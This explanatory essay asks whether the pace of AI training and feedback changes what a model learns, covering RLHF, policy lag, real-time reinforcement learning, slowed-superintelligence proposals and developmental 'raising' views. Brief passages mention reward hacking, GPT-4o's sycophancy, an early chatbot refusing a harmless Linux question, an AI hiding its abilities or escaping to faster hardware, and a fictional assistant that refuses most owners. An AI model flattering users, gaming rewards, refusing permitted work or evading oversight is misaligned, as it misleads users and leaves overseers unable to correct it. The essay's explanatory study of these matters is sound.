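# Does the speed of an AI system's interaction with its teachers change what it learns?

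## How an AI system learns from teachers, and what "speed" can mean

AI systems such as chatbots learn partly from teachers. A teacher here is whatever supplies the learning signal. This can be a person who rates or corrects the system's answers, a program that predicts what such a person would prefer, or another AI model. The speed of teaching can mean how soon feedback follows an answer, which may be a fraction of a second or a week, or how long a company takes to teach the same lessons, which may be a month or a year.

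People disagree about whether the pace of an AI system's interaction with its teachers changes what the system learns to do or prioritize. Some think pace makes no difference. Others think an AI should develop slowly, and still others think feedback works best when it comes quickly and concerns what the system is currently doing. Part of the disagreement is over the word "speed", which has at least five meanings here. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how training works.

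### From raw text to an assistant

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating.

Pretraining comes first. The training program feeds the model passages, largely from the web, and compares its predictions with the tokens that really follow. It then changes the weights slightly so that the right tokens become more probable. One such change, worked out from a batch of examples, is an update. In its simplest form:

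$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $g$ is the gradient (the direction in which the error on this batch grows fastest), and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in the opposite direction. Despite its name, the learning rate sets the step size per update, not per hour or day. The formula has no term for elapsed time, and the argument that wall-clock time is irrelevant starts from this fact.

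A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then went off topic, mentioning the Gregorian calendar, the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

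Fine-tuning on examples does the first part of that repair. The model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of questions with good answers, and only the answers' tokens count towards the error. The recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022 used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other AI models. Developers make smaller updates at this stage because the dataset is small and the model is already capable. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in fine-tuning, which is thirty times lower.

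In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model learns from its own attempts. It writes several answers to a question, something scores them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. In mathematics, a program can often score the answers by checking the result. Whether an answer is kind, clear or wise is a matter of judgement, so a judge has to score it.

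Developers combine and repeat these stages in many orders, and each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. For instance, the final reinforcement-learning run in *Olmo 3* (2025) began from a version the developers had already tuned on preferences. What a model learns in one stage therefore depends partly on its earlier training.

### The RLHF loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements into a score. The model being trained, called the policy, first writes two answers to the same message. Suppose a user writes in a panic about a presentation tomorrow. One answer briskly tells the user to stop overthinking it, and the other more warmly suggests one practice run and some rest. A rater picks the warmer one.

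After many thousands of such choices, engineers fit a reward model to them. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra part that outputs a single number, $r$, for any answer. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links these numbers to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

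Then the policy trains against the reward model. It answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and updates push the policy towards higher scores. Most developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of its starting version:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that distance. After this round, people may compare the improved policy's answers, which starts the loop again.

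The two halves of the loop run at very different speeds. Human comparisons come in slowly. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as weekly batches over six weeks, with the team hoping for a visible gain by the fourth or fifth week. The reward model is trained to imitate human judgement, so it can score answers at machine speed, day and night, without waiting for a vendor.

A stored copy also goes out of date. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, warn that reward models quickly go stale as the policy changes, and that this invites reward hacking: scoring well on the training signal without doing what the teacher wanted. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite a measurement from early RLHF work in which the policy's answers were, on average, more than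 $e^{25}$ times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. Small shifts can add up to this factor of about 70 billion, since making each of some 500 tokens 5% more probable nearly reaches it. A reward model trained only on the starting model's answers therefore has to extrapolate to many of the new ones. According to Ye and colleagues, reward models of this kind are right about 70% of the time even on answers similar to their training data.

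Many of the judges are now AI models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but more systematically biased. In a newer method, on-policy distillation, a second model scores every token the learner writes, and the learner rarely has to wait for the scores.

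### Fresh and stale lessons

Feedback is offline when teachers make all their judgements before training starts. It is online when a teacher judges the current policy's answers during training. Rosset and colleagues place batched on-policy learning between the two. The policy writes a dataset of answers, the teacher judges them, and the policy trains on them, perhaps several times, before writing the next batch.

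*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats these arrangements as points on a single scale. One copy of the model writes answers and another learns from them. After every $s$ updates, the writing copy receives the learner's new weights. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when $s = \infty$, since the writing copy then never changes. Settings of 5, 10 or 100 lie in between.

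"Online" can mislead, however, because it doesn't specify whether people are giving new judgements. In the instruction-following experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, an off-the-shelf reward model scored new answers at every step, but no person gave a new judgement. In much of what the field calls online training, the answers likewise come from the latest version of the learner, while any human judgement behind the scores is no newer than the reward model.

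The fresh answers are on-policy data, meaning the current version of the model wrote them. Few large training runs use only on-policy data, because writing answers is slow and waiting for them leaves expensive chips idle. Developers instead have the model write and learn at the same time, so some answers come from an older version. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) defines policy lag as the age, in updates, of the version that wrote the answer. If version 500 wrote it and version 503 learns from it, the lag is three. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, call it "policy age" and cap it at one or two updates in the runs they report.

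*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that lag builds up at two stages, while the model is writing an answer and while the finished answer waits in a pool. Writing alone can cause significant lag, since a reasoning model may spend 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more on one problem. The system in *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, swaps in new weights in the middle of an answer, so several versions of the model may write different parts of it. *Olmo 3* does the same and reports up to four times the throughput on the same hardware with no loss of accuracy.

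Policy lag and feedback delay are easy to confuse. Policy lag is the number of updates between the version of the model that wrote an answer and the version being trained on it. Feedback delay is the time, in seconds or days, between an answer and the verdict on it.

### Five things called speed

A hypothetical training run shows the difference. A company trains an assistant for 100 days. Each day, raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and overnight the engineers refit the reward model with the new comparisons. The policy is also updated 200 times a day, each time using 100 answers that the reward model has scored. People therefore read 200 answers a day, while the reward model scores 20,000. After 100 days, the raters have made 10,000 comparisons and the policy has been updated 20,000 times.

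| What "speed" may mean | In this run | A slower version |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the learner responds | The assistant answers a rater in 2 seconds | It answers in 20 seconds |
| Feedback delay | A rater's verdict arrives after 1 day | It arrives after 5 days |
| Updates per fresh human judgement | 200 updates to 100 comparisons a day, or 2 | 200 updates to 400 comparisons, or 0.5 |
| How quickly lessons get harder or change | Hard questions begin on day 26 | They begin on day 51 |
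| Length of the whole education | 100 days | 200 days |

A slower reply can affect a model's weights only through the rater, who has longer to think or reads something into the delay. Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent when it replies too fast. If raters share that impression, an 18-second wait will change their ratings, and training on those ratings will change the model.

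The effect of the longer feedback delay, five days, depends on whether training continues in the meantime. If it does, the policy has been updated 1,000 times by the time the verdicts arrive, and they may concern habits it no longer has. If training pauses, the policy is still the one that wrote the answers, so the verdicts are not out of date.

The number of updates per fresh human judgement can change while the run still takes 100 days. Lowering it from 2 to 0.5 requires 30,000 extra comparisons, which cost $30,000 to $300,000 at one to ten dollars each. The reward model is then trained on more human judgements, and on judgements of more recent answers.

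If the hard questions start on day 51 instead of day 26 and the run still ends on day 100, updates on them fall from 15,000 to 10,000. A worse result on hard problems might then come from the slower progression or from less practice. Researchers call the rule that governs such a progression a pacing function. A fair test of a pacing function has to hold the amount of practice equal.

Doubling the length of the education is the most ambiguous change. The company could run the same 20,000 updates on slower chips, make 40,000 updates, or pause every week while staff inspect the model and correct the lessons. Only the first option changes the time without also changing the number of updates or the lessons. Sharma and colleagues reason that slower chips should not affect final accuracy when writing and learning strictly alternate, because each update still receives the same batch; when the two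 overlap, timing can change which answers are ready.

The public argument over whether companies should slow AI development is about how soon more capable systems arrive and whether safeguards and laws will be ready for them. That question is separate from these five meanings of speed. A company could wait two years between models and still train each one on split-second feedback from a machine.

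### Measuring what a system has learned

A model's abilities are comparatively easy to measure by giving it problems that were not in its training data and counting the right answers. Its values are harder to measure because its score on the trained task can hide them. "Values" here means the priorities a model shows in its behaviour, especially in situations unlike its training.

Suppose that in the invented run every user who states an opinion is right. A policy that has learned to be accurate will agree with these users, and so will one that has learned only to please them. Both earn the same reward, so a tester can't tell them apart by looking at the training curve. The tester has to write new conversations in which the user is wrong and see what each policy does.

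The score can also rise while the behaviour gets worse. Lambert calls this over-optimization and distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its examples and fails on new ones of the same kind. An over-optimized model earns higher scores from the reward model even on new questions, but the reward model measures the wrong thing. Anthropic researchers showed part of this in 2022 by splitting a set of human preferences in half, fitting a reward model to each half, and training a policy against one of them. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Because both halves came from one dataset, this check can miss biases they share. If the raters were fond of flattery, for example, flattery would raise both scores.

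In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", it replied with admiration. Lambert attributes such behaviour partly to preference data that reward a supportive tone above accuracy.

An early chat model refused to tell a user how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) on the ground that harming living beings is wrong. The model seems to have applied a lesson about harm to the word "kill" regardless of its meaning. But Lambert cautions that training is not the whole explanation for refusals like this, and points to deployment settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. A comparison of the values of a quickly taught model and a slowly taught one therefore has to use the same system prompt for both.

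## The view that the clock makes no difference

The simplest answer is that pace itself has no effect on what a model learns. On this view, the final weights depend on the starting weights, the examples, their order, the update rule and some random choices made during training, but not on elapsed time. Two runs that match on all of these will produce the same model, even if one takes a day and the other a year.

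A training run is a long chain of updates, and the argument is easiest to check when the chain is written as a recursion:

$$S_{t+1} = F(S_t,\, B_t,\, h_t,\, \epsilon_t)$$

$S_t$ is everything the training program carries forward after update $t$, including the weights, the running averages of recent gradients that many update rules keep, and the state of the random-number generator. $B_t$ is the next batch of examples with the teacher's scores or corrections, $h_t$ is the settings, such as the learning rate, and $\epsilon_t$ is rounding error in the hardware. Anyone who has $S_0$ and the full sequence of batches, settings and rounding errors can work out the final weights without knowing when any of the updates happened.

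People who want to audit AI training rely on much the same list. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for an outside inspector to check which data went into a model. The developer hands over the ordered data, the settings (including random seeds) and a series of saved weights. The inspector can then re-run chosen stretches of training to check whether each set of weights leads to the next. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls a similar bundle a "training transcript", and neither paper's list includes timestamps.

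### Rounding differences between real runs

Timing does affect training in one narrow sense, because real runs can differ slightly even when everything else matches. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A graphics chip splits its sums among thousands of parallel threads, and small delays in fetching numbers from memory can change which numbers it adds first.

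Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, measured how much the type of chip changes a trained model. When they repeated a run on one type of chip, they could get identical results every time. On different types of chip, the same data order and seed led to different weights, but changing the data order had a much larger effect. Averaged over ten pairs of models, the distance between the final weights was 1.1 when only the chip differed and 133.2 when the data order differed. For the models' outputs, the distances were 0.26 and 5.3.

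Choi and colleagues called this hardware noise irreducible. A year later, Srivastava and colleagues removed it across three types of chip by recording how the first machine rounded borderline values and making the second round them the same way. The noise is also unrelated to the content of the lessons, so there is no reason to expect it to push a more slowly taught model in any particular direction.

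### A model with one weight

A model small enough to train by hand shows the difference between order and pace. It consists of one number, $w$, which starts at 0. Each lesson supplies a target, and the update moves $w$ halfway there:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{target} - w)$$

With targets of 1, 1 and 0, $w$ moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.375. The teacher can give all three lessons in a second or spread them over a year, and $w$ still ends at 0.375. If the teacher gives the same lessons in the order 0, 1 and 1, $w$ stays at 0, then moves to 0.5 and 0.75. The final value doubles because the last lesson always counts for a half, the one before it for a quarter, and the first for an eighth.

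A person who had three lessons in a year would forget things between them, but the number $w$ doesn't change between updates. An engineer could write a rule that shrinks $w$ a little every hour, and pace would then matter directly. Weight decay, the closest method in common use, shrinks the weights a little at every update, so its effect also depends on the number of updates and not on the time between them.

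### Stopping and restarting

Hardware failures often interrupt the training of large models. *ZOCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites OPT-175B, a language model from Meta whose training took at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones over two months. After each failure, the program loads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and continues from there.

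Sun and colleagues tested whether an interrupted training run can end with exactly the weights it would have had without the interruption. They fine-tuned language models with a method that nudges all the weights in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the errors, and steps towards the side with the lower error. They crashed one run once and another three times. After every step they computed a digital fingerprint of the full set of weights, and the fingerprints always matched those of an uninterrupted run. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) similarly requires two runs from the same checkpoint, with the same seed, to agree to the last bit before any measurement begins.

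A restart has this property only if it restores everything. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes building speech recognition for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, warns that two consecutive jobs of 20,000 steps are generally not equivalent to one of 40,000. The second job may rebuild the running averages differently or start at another place in the data. Developers may also restart from the best intermediate version instead of the last one. All of these change the state or the examples, which the recursion already includes, and none depends on the length of the pause.

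### How time can still get in

The argument assumes that both runs receive the same batches. With a fixed collection of text, developers can make sure of that. In reinforcement learning, a batch doesn't exist until the model has acted and a teacher or an environment has responded:

$$B_t = G(S_{t-k},\, T_\tau,\, E_\tau)$$

Here $k$ is the policy lag, and $T_\tau$ and $E_\tau$ are the teacher and the environment at clock time $\tau$. Clock time now appears in the mathematics, but it affects only which examples the learner gets.

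There are at least five ways this can happen. In the one-number model, each gives a different result from the original 0.375:

| How time gets in | What happens to the lessons 1, 1, 0 | Final $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| The environment does not wait | The learner is still busy when the second lesson comes, and misses it | 0.25 |
| The teacher behaves differently | With longer to think, the teacher changes the third target to 1 | 0.875 |
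| Examples go stale | The teacher works out the third correction when $w$ is 0.5, and it arrives when $w$ is 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The teacher or the world changes | By the second lesson the right answer has become 0, and it stays 0 | 0.125 |
| The learner can perceive time | The learner keeps separate numbers for weekdays and weekends, and the third lesson falls on a Saturday | 0.75 on weekdays, 0 at weekends |

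The second and third rows depend on facts about teachers and training systems, such as whether people teach a slow learner differently and how much harm an outdated correction does. The fourth depends on what changes in the meantime. Over a year, a company may replace its raters or rewrite its guidelines, and facts about the world may change. The fifth requires some sign of time in the model's input, such as a date in the prompt.

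So the invariance argument doesn't prove that slow and fast teaching will have the same result, but anyone who expects different results has to say which examples, scores or inputs would change. Extra time alone doesn't help the model absorb a lesson, because its weights don't change between updates.

### Slowing a trained model

The same reasoning applies to a model that has finished training. If a computer takes an hour to compute each token instead of a fraction of a second, the model assigns the same probabilities to the possible next tokens. It writes the same text if the random choices are the same, apart from any effects of rounding.

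Lester Leong turned this into a safety proposal in *Slowed ASI*, an online post about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Leong takes three sources of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (better thinking, faster thinking, and many agents working together) and treats total intelligence as the product of quality, speed and number of agents. Developers could then raise the quality while cutting the speed, which would give people time to check the system's work and intervene. Leong imagines a plant that produces a theory as good as Einstein's relativity but takes 30 or 40 years, where Einstein took about ten.

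Leong wanted the slowness to come from the hardware itself. The candidates include computers made of DNA, enzymes or oscillating chemical reactions, which nobody could speed up past a certain point. Developers might train the system on ordinary chips first, then move it to the slow medium to finish its development. A commenter suggested slowing down ordinary computers instead. Leong agreed this would be a good way to test the idea, but worried that an AI on even a slow conventional computer might think faster than a person and could more easily escape to faster hardware.

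Multiplying quality by speed is the weakest part of the proposal. If the two could be traded freely, a chimpanzee with enough time would discover relativity. Leong raises this example too and leaves open whether extra time can ever make up for a supervisor's lower intelligence.

Leong first used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight without taking turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, played by reading text summaries of the game and replying with lists of orders. In an earlier study, where the game paused for its replies, the model had won about half its games against the built-in opponent at level 5. The model won none when Leong let the game keep running. Leong therefore switched to level 1, "Very Easy", and added delays on top of the model's average response time of about 6 seconds.

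| Added delay, relative to normal response time | Approximate time per response | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 100% | 12 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 200% | 18 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| 300% | 25 seconds | 7 of 10 |
| 400% | 31 seconds | 2 of 10 |
| 500% | 37 seconds | 0 of 10 |

Ten games per setting are too few to distinguish nine wins from seven, but the fall from ten to zero is not chance. Leong thought the model kept making the right decisions but made them too late. A log from a game it was losing partly supports this. Nearly 14 minutes in, the model correctly reported that it needed more military buildings. But its play had problems other than delay, since it also had 12,120 unspent minerals and an "army" of 32 workers, and described this as the early stage of the game.

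The models' weights did not change during any of these games, so the test measures how well a trained model performs when its answers come late, not what a model would learn if its answers had always come late.

### Whether a slow agent would learn to play differently

A commenter on Leong's results made this objection in detail, arguing that some of GPT-3.5's losses came from inexperience with being slow, since it had never trained at these speeds. A fast player can control each unit from moment to moment, but a slow one would do better to build defences that fire without orders and to concentrate on the economy and long-range plans. The commenter compared the test to removing the queen from a chess program that has never practised without one and so plays worse than it could.

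If this is right, the experiment makes slowed-down systems look weaker, and so safer, than they would be after some practice. The commenter proposed training agents from scratch at many different speeds in a game as simple as Pong.

Leong replied that future models might not need the practice, because a model that reasons before acting could notice that it was too slow and change its strategy on the spot. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, though with models that are now old. They built three games that move forward after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has finished thinking. An agent based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, planned several moves ahead. It scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per step, but only 0.05 when the game allowed 4,000. It kept carrying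 out plans for situations that no longer existed. In one game of Snake, it steered into a wall because the snake had moved while it was thinking. R1 did not adapt as Leong hoped, but much stronger models might.

### Training in a world that does not wait

Research on real-time reinforcement learning bears more directly on the commenter's claim, because its agents do learn. In the usual setup, the environment stays still while the agent chooses an action. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018) points out that many real environments keep changing while the agent computes, so an action that was right when it started may be wrong by the time it finishes.

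Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to a third of a second between choosing an action and carrying it out. All the agents had the same amount of practice, 200 million frames. Longer delays led to clearly lower scores in five of the games, and the result in Ms. Pacman was slightly mixed. But the agents were also scored while playing with their delays, so we can't tell from the scores whether the delays made them learn less well or just made the games harder to play.

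Experiments with the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee showed more clearly what delayed agents need to learn. Firoiu and colleagues gave some agents an extra network to predict what the game would look like when their action took effect, a skill that an agent without a delay has little use for. In matches between agents with the same delay, those that predicted the whole delay beat those that predicted half of it or none. Against a professional player ranked 41st in the world, an agent without prediction lost all six games. An agent with the same delay and a predictor won three of eight, after less than half as many days of training.

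The mathematics supports the commenter too. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, show that an agent's speed defines a new decision problem, and that the best policy for it is in general not the best policy for the original. They split the agent's regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with perfect play, into three parts:

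$$\Delta_{\text{realtime}} = \Delta_{\text{learn}} + \Delta_{\text{inaction}} + \Delta_{\text{delay}}$$

The first part of the loss comes from ordinary learning and exploration. The second comes from moments when the agent has no action ready and a default, such as standing still, takes over. The third comes from acting on old information. A Game Boy shows about 60 frames a second, so an agent that needs half a second per decision controls roughly one frame in 30. In the worst case, the loss from inaction continues at the same rate however much the agent practises.

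More computers can reduce that loss. Riemer and colleagues ran many copies of an agent's network with staggered starts, so that one of them always had an action ready. In Tetris, networks of a million or more parameters did no better than random play when they computed one action at a time, while staggered networks as large as a billion parameters scored much higher. Staggered networks still act on old information, and how much this hurt them depended on how predictable the game was. Agents surpassed human scores in Krull in spite of a long delay, but struggled to keep up with human players in Boxing, where the opponent moves erratically.

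Ramstedt and Pal (2019) proved in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a real-time problem can be rewritten as an ordinary turn-based one in which the action already under way is part of the situation the agent sees. A standard learning algorithm did worse on the rewritten problems than on the originals, and a new algorithm designed for them did better. The proof covers the case where the agent takes exactly one time step to decide. Someone who thinks the clock makes no difference can accept these results because, at least in that case, changing the speed amounts to changing the task, and different tasks teach different things.

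### The same model under two clocks

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) came closest to comparing clocks alone in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, to play versions of Frogger and Snake. For one copy, the game paused until the model finished reasoning. For another, the game moved on after a set number of tokens. The training settings were otherwise the same. All the copies then took the same tests at the same speeds, so differences in score reflect what they had learned, not just how hard the tests were.

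In Snake, at the fastest speed of 50 tokens per move, the copy from the waiting world earned 0.02 of the possible reward and the copy from the moving world earned 0.55. At 200 tokens per move, the scores were 0.16 and 0.56. On a version of the game that neither had practised, the scores at the fastest speed were 0.01 and 0.52.

Two further changes raised the scores. First, the developers showed the model each new state of the game while it was still reasoning, so that it could track the passage of time. This helped most when the model had time to use the information. The score rose from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per move, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 at 50. Second, they began training at 1,600 tokens per move and gradually sped the game up. The score at 50 tokens rose from 0.60 to 0.85, so even at high speed the model played better than when it had trained under constant time pressure from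 the start.

The copies also failed in different ways. In a version of Frogger they had not practised, played at the fastest speed, the copy from the waiting world lost every game because something hit it while it was still thinking. A copy whose reasoning the program cut off before each move lost 76% of its games through bad moves and none through inaction. The copy with all three real-time changes won 69% of its games and lost the rest through a mixture of bad moves and inaction. During training it had made bad moves about as rarely as the copy from the waiting world, so the main difference between the two was that it had learned when to stop thinking.

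This is good evidence for the commenter's objection, at least in small models and simple games. It also fits the invariance argument, since the two copies met different situations, and only one of them saw cars arrive while it was reasoning. Schneider and colleagues measured time in tokens, so running the same training on chips half as fast would have changed nothing.

The result applies less directly to a chatbot, which usually works in turns. A user's question doesn't change while the model writes its answer, and a reward model can score the answer no matter how long it took to write. Time pressure matters more for robots, for agents that operate live systems, and for any model whose training penalizes slow answers.

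These real-time experiments scored apples eaten, roads crossed and fights won, but none measured values. A habit of acting before checking might carry over from a fast game to a medical question, or it might disappear once the time pressure is removed. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model under different time limits, then give all of them unlimited time in conversations where the user is confidently wrong. If the copies still differed in when they corrected the user, the time limits would have changed their priorities as well as how they act under time pressure.

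## The view that an AI should be raised slowly

Someone can accept that a computer forgets nothing between updates and still think that an AI ought to have a childhood. On this developmental view, an AI should acquire its values along with its abilities, over a long education with patient teachers, much as a child does. People who hold the view often run three claims together:

- Lessons about values should come early, before or alongside most of the abilities.
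- Lessons should build on one another and involve dealings with other minds.
- The process has to take human time.

Only the last of these is about how long training takes. A company could put lessons about honesty on the first day of the 100-day run described earlier, arrange the rest from easy to hard, write them as conversations, and still finish the run in ten days by using faster chips.

### Turing's child machine

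In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed educating a machine. He wanted a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation, and doubted that it would need more than a billion binary digits. At his own working rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, if they never had to throw any work away. Writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it looked quicker, so the developmental view began partly as a way to save time.

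Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. This assumption concerns the teachers' effort and doesn't specify how many years it would be spread over. Turing also noted that parts of the machines of 1950 ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated this as a margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere and did not suggest using it to shorten the machine's childhood.

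The teacher's means of communication also limits how quickly a pupil learns, even if the pupil is fast. Turing pointed out that a pupil who receives nothing but rewards and punishments can get at most about one bit of information from each. If each signal halves the remaining possibilities, picking one word out of 1,024 takes ten signals, and teaching a 200-word poem this way takes 2,000. Turing imagined a child learning a poem through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. He wanted a second, "unemotional" channel for instructions, such as orders in a symbolic language, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

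Turing expected to need several attempts. The experimenter would teach a child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This ought to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause. But every attempt includes an education, and if that education took 20 years, testing ten designs one after another would take 200 years.

### Chiang's digital creatures

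The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined such an upbringing in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010). A company called Blue Gamma breeds digital animals, or "digients", and sells them as pets that can learn to talk. New digients need a few months of their own time to learn to see, move and handle objects. The company runs this stage at high speed in a "hothouse", so it takes about a week. It then switches to real time for language and social life, because human trainers have to take part.

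Later in the story, researchers copy digients that have learned to read, put them on private islands with libraries and teaching software, and run the islands much faster than real time to see whether a civilization develops. At first the digients still study when it is time for school. With no one to reinforce their habits, they gradually lose their skills, and every population goes feral. The researchers then add more varied digients, automated incentives and hardships. A few of the new populations avoid going feral, but none makes technological progress. The researchers blame the digients' genome, but Derek, an animator who is raising two digients, blames the lack of care, since he thinks "complex minds can't develop on their own."

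Chiang made these results up, so they can't show how a real system would behave. As a thought experiment, they show how easily the effect of speed can be confused with the effect of having no people around. The islands ran fast and had no people on them. If the researchers had run the same islands at normal speed, still without people, the digients would have had the same experiences and gone feral just as surely, only over more years. To attribute the result to speed, the researchers would have needed a fast population with equally fast teachers.

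Another company in the story breeds a line of asocial, obsessive digients called Sophonce. The few usable ones study happily with tutoring software, run faster than real time, for what they experience as weeks without going feral. Some beat the sociable digients on mathematics tests. But one widely copied puzzle-solver can talk about little except wanting puzzles, and a personal assistant named Andro refuses to work for anyone but its first owner. Retraining Andro from earlier saved copies takes several years, but this has to be done only once because its maker can then copy the result, and it sells hundreds of thousands of copies.

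The novella's strongest statement about time comes from Ana, a former zookeeper who has raised a digient named Jax for many years. After a failed sales pitch, she reflects that twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years to create, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". In computer science, a string of data $x$ is incompressible if no program shorter than $x$ itself can produce it:

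$$K(x) \geq |x|$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, and $|x|$ is the length of $x$. The time a learner needs to take in the data is a different quantity:

$$t = \frac{|x|}{r}$$

where $r$ is the rate at which the data arrive. Incompressibility means that $|x|$ can't shrink, but it puts no limit on $r$. A file of random numbers won't compress, and a faster connection will still deliver it sooner. So even if nobody can summarize twenty years of experience, a learner could have all of it in less time if the world providing it ran faster. Human teachers can't run faster, which is why Ana's conclusion is plausible for lessons that need a person.

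Ana made a similar argument in her pitch a few minutes earlier, saying that a large enough society of digients would no longer depend on people and could run at hothouse speed without going feral. She doubted that it would produce a genius, but her argument implies that company is what digients need most. Blue Gamma also shortens childhood without running the digients faster. Its staff in Australia and England train them while the American office is closed, and some owners share a digient across time zones so that it matures sooner.

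### Educating an early general AI

In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang turned Turing's idea into a safety proposal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle situations its designers did not foresee. They argued that no mathematical proof could guarantee such a system's safety, because its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design. But they said it would have to start out like a baby, with no experience and only the resources people gave it. At first it could not charm its guards or hide its abilities, so its developers would have time to guide it through stages of moral development and teach it the risks of aggression and the value of relationships.

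Bieger and colleagues opposed calls to slow or stop AGI research, and they wanted a learning environment that made learning fast and reliable. They proposed that developers should let the system develop only as far as they are comfortable with, and use what they observe to improve it before going on. In practice, the system would learn quickly between pauses for inspection. This works only if no single step takes a system from harmless to dangerous, which Bieger and colleagues thought was a safe assumption.

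Language models have not had this kind of infancy. Bieger and colleagues warned that learning to read, combined with internet access, could let a system acquire vast knowledge, and they wanted developers to guard against it. A chatbot has read much of the web by the end of pretraining, usually before anyone has rated any of its answers.

In a forum discussion of *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (Kaj Sotala, 2015), one participant described an "extended childhood" in which developers would gradually raise an AI's intelligence and power while telling it which of its actions were good or bad. The AI would try to earn approval and, in doing so, form concepts close to human morality. The participant saw two weaknesses: the AI's values would depend heavily on those of its programmers, and the plan depended on AI improving slowly enough to leave time for a childhood.

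The reply accepted the plan to raise an AI but not the slow pace. An AI at the level of a human child could start teaching itself by reading, which can go much faster on a computer. People would then need ways to speed up human interaction and supervision to match. Reward models and AI judges are attempts at this. They give the AI feedback sooner, but they only approximate human judgment, and their errors may change what it learns.

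### Raising a model by rewriting its text

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, applied the developmental view to language models. They object to the usual order of training, in which a model gets most of its abilities in pretraining and its values afterwards. They compare values added this way to lipstick on a pig, a thin layer that a clever prompt or a little more training can remove. They expect values and skills to be much harder to separate if the model learns both from the same text.

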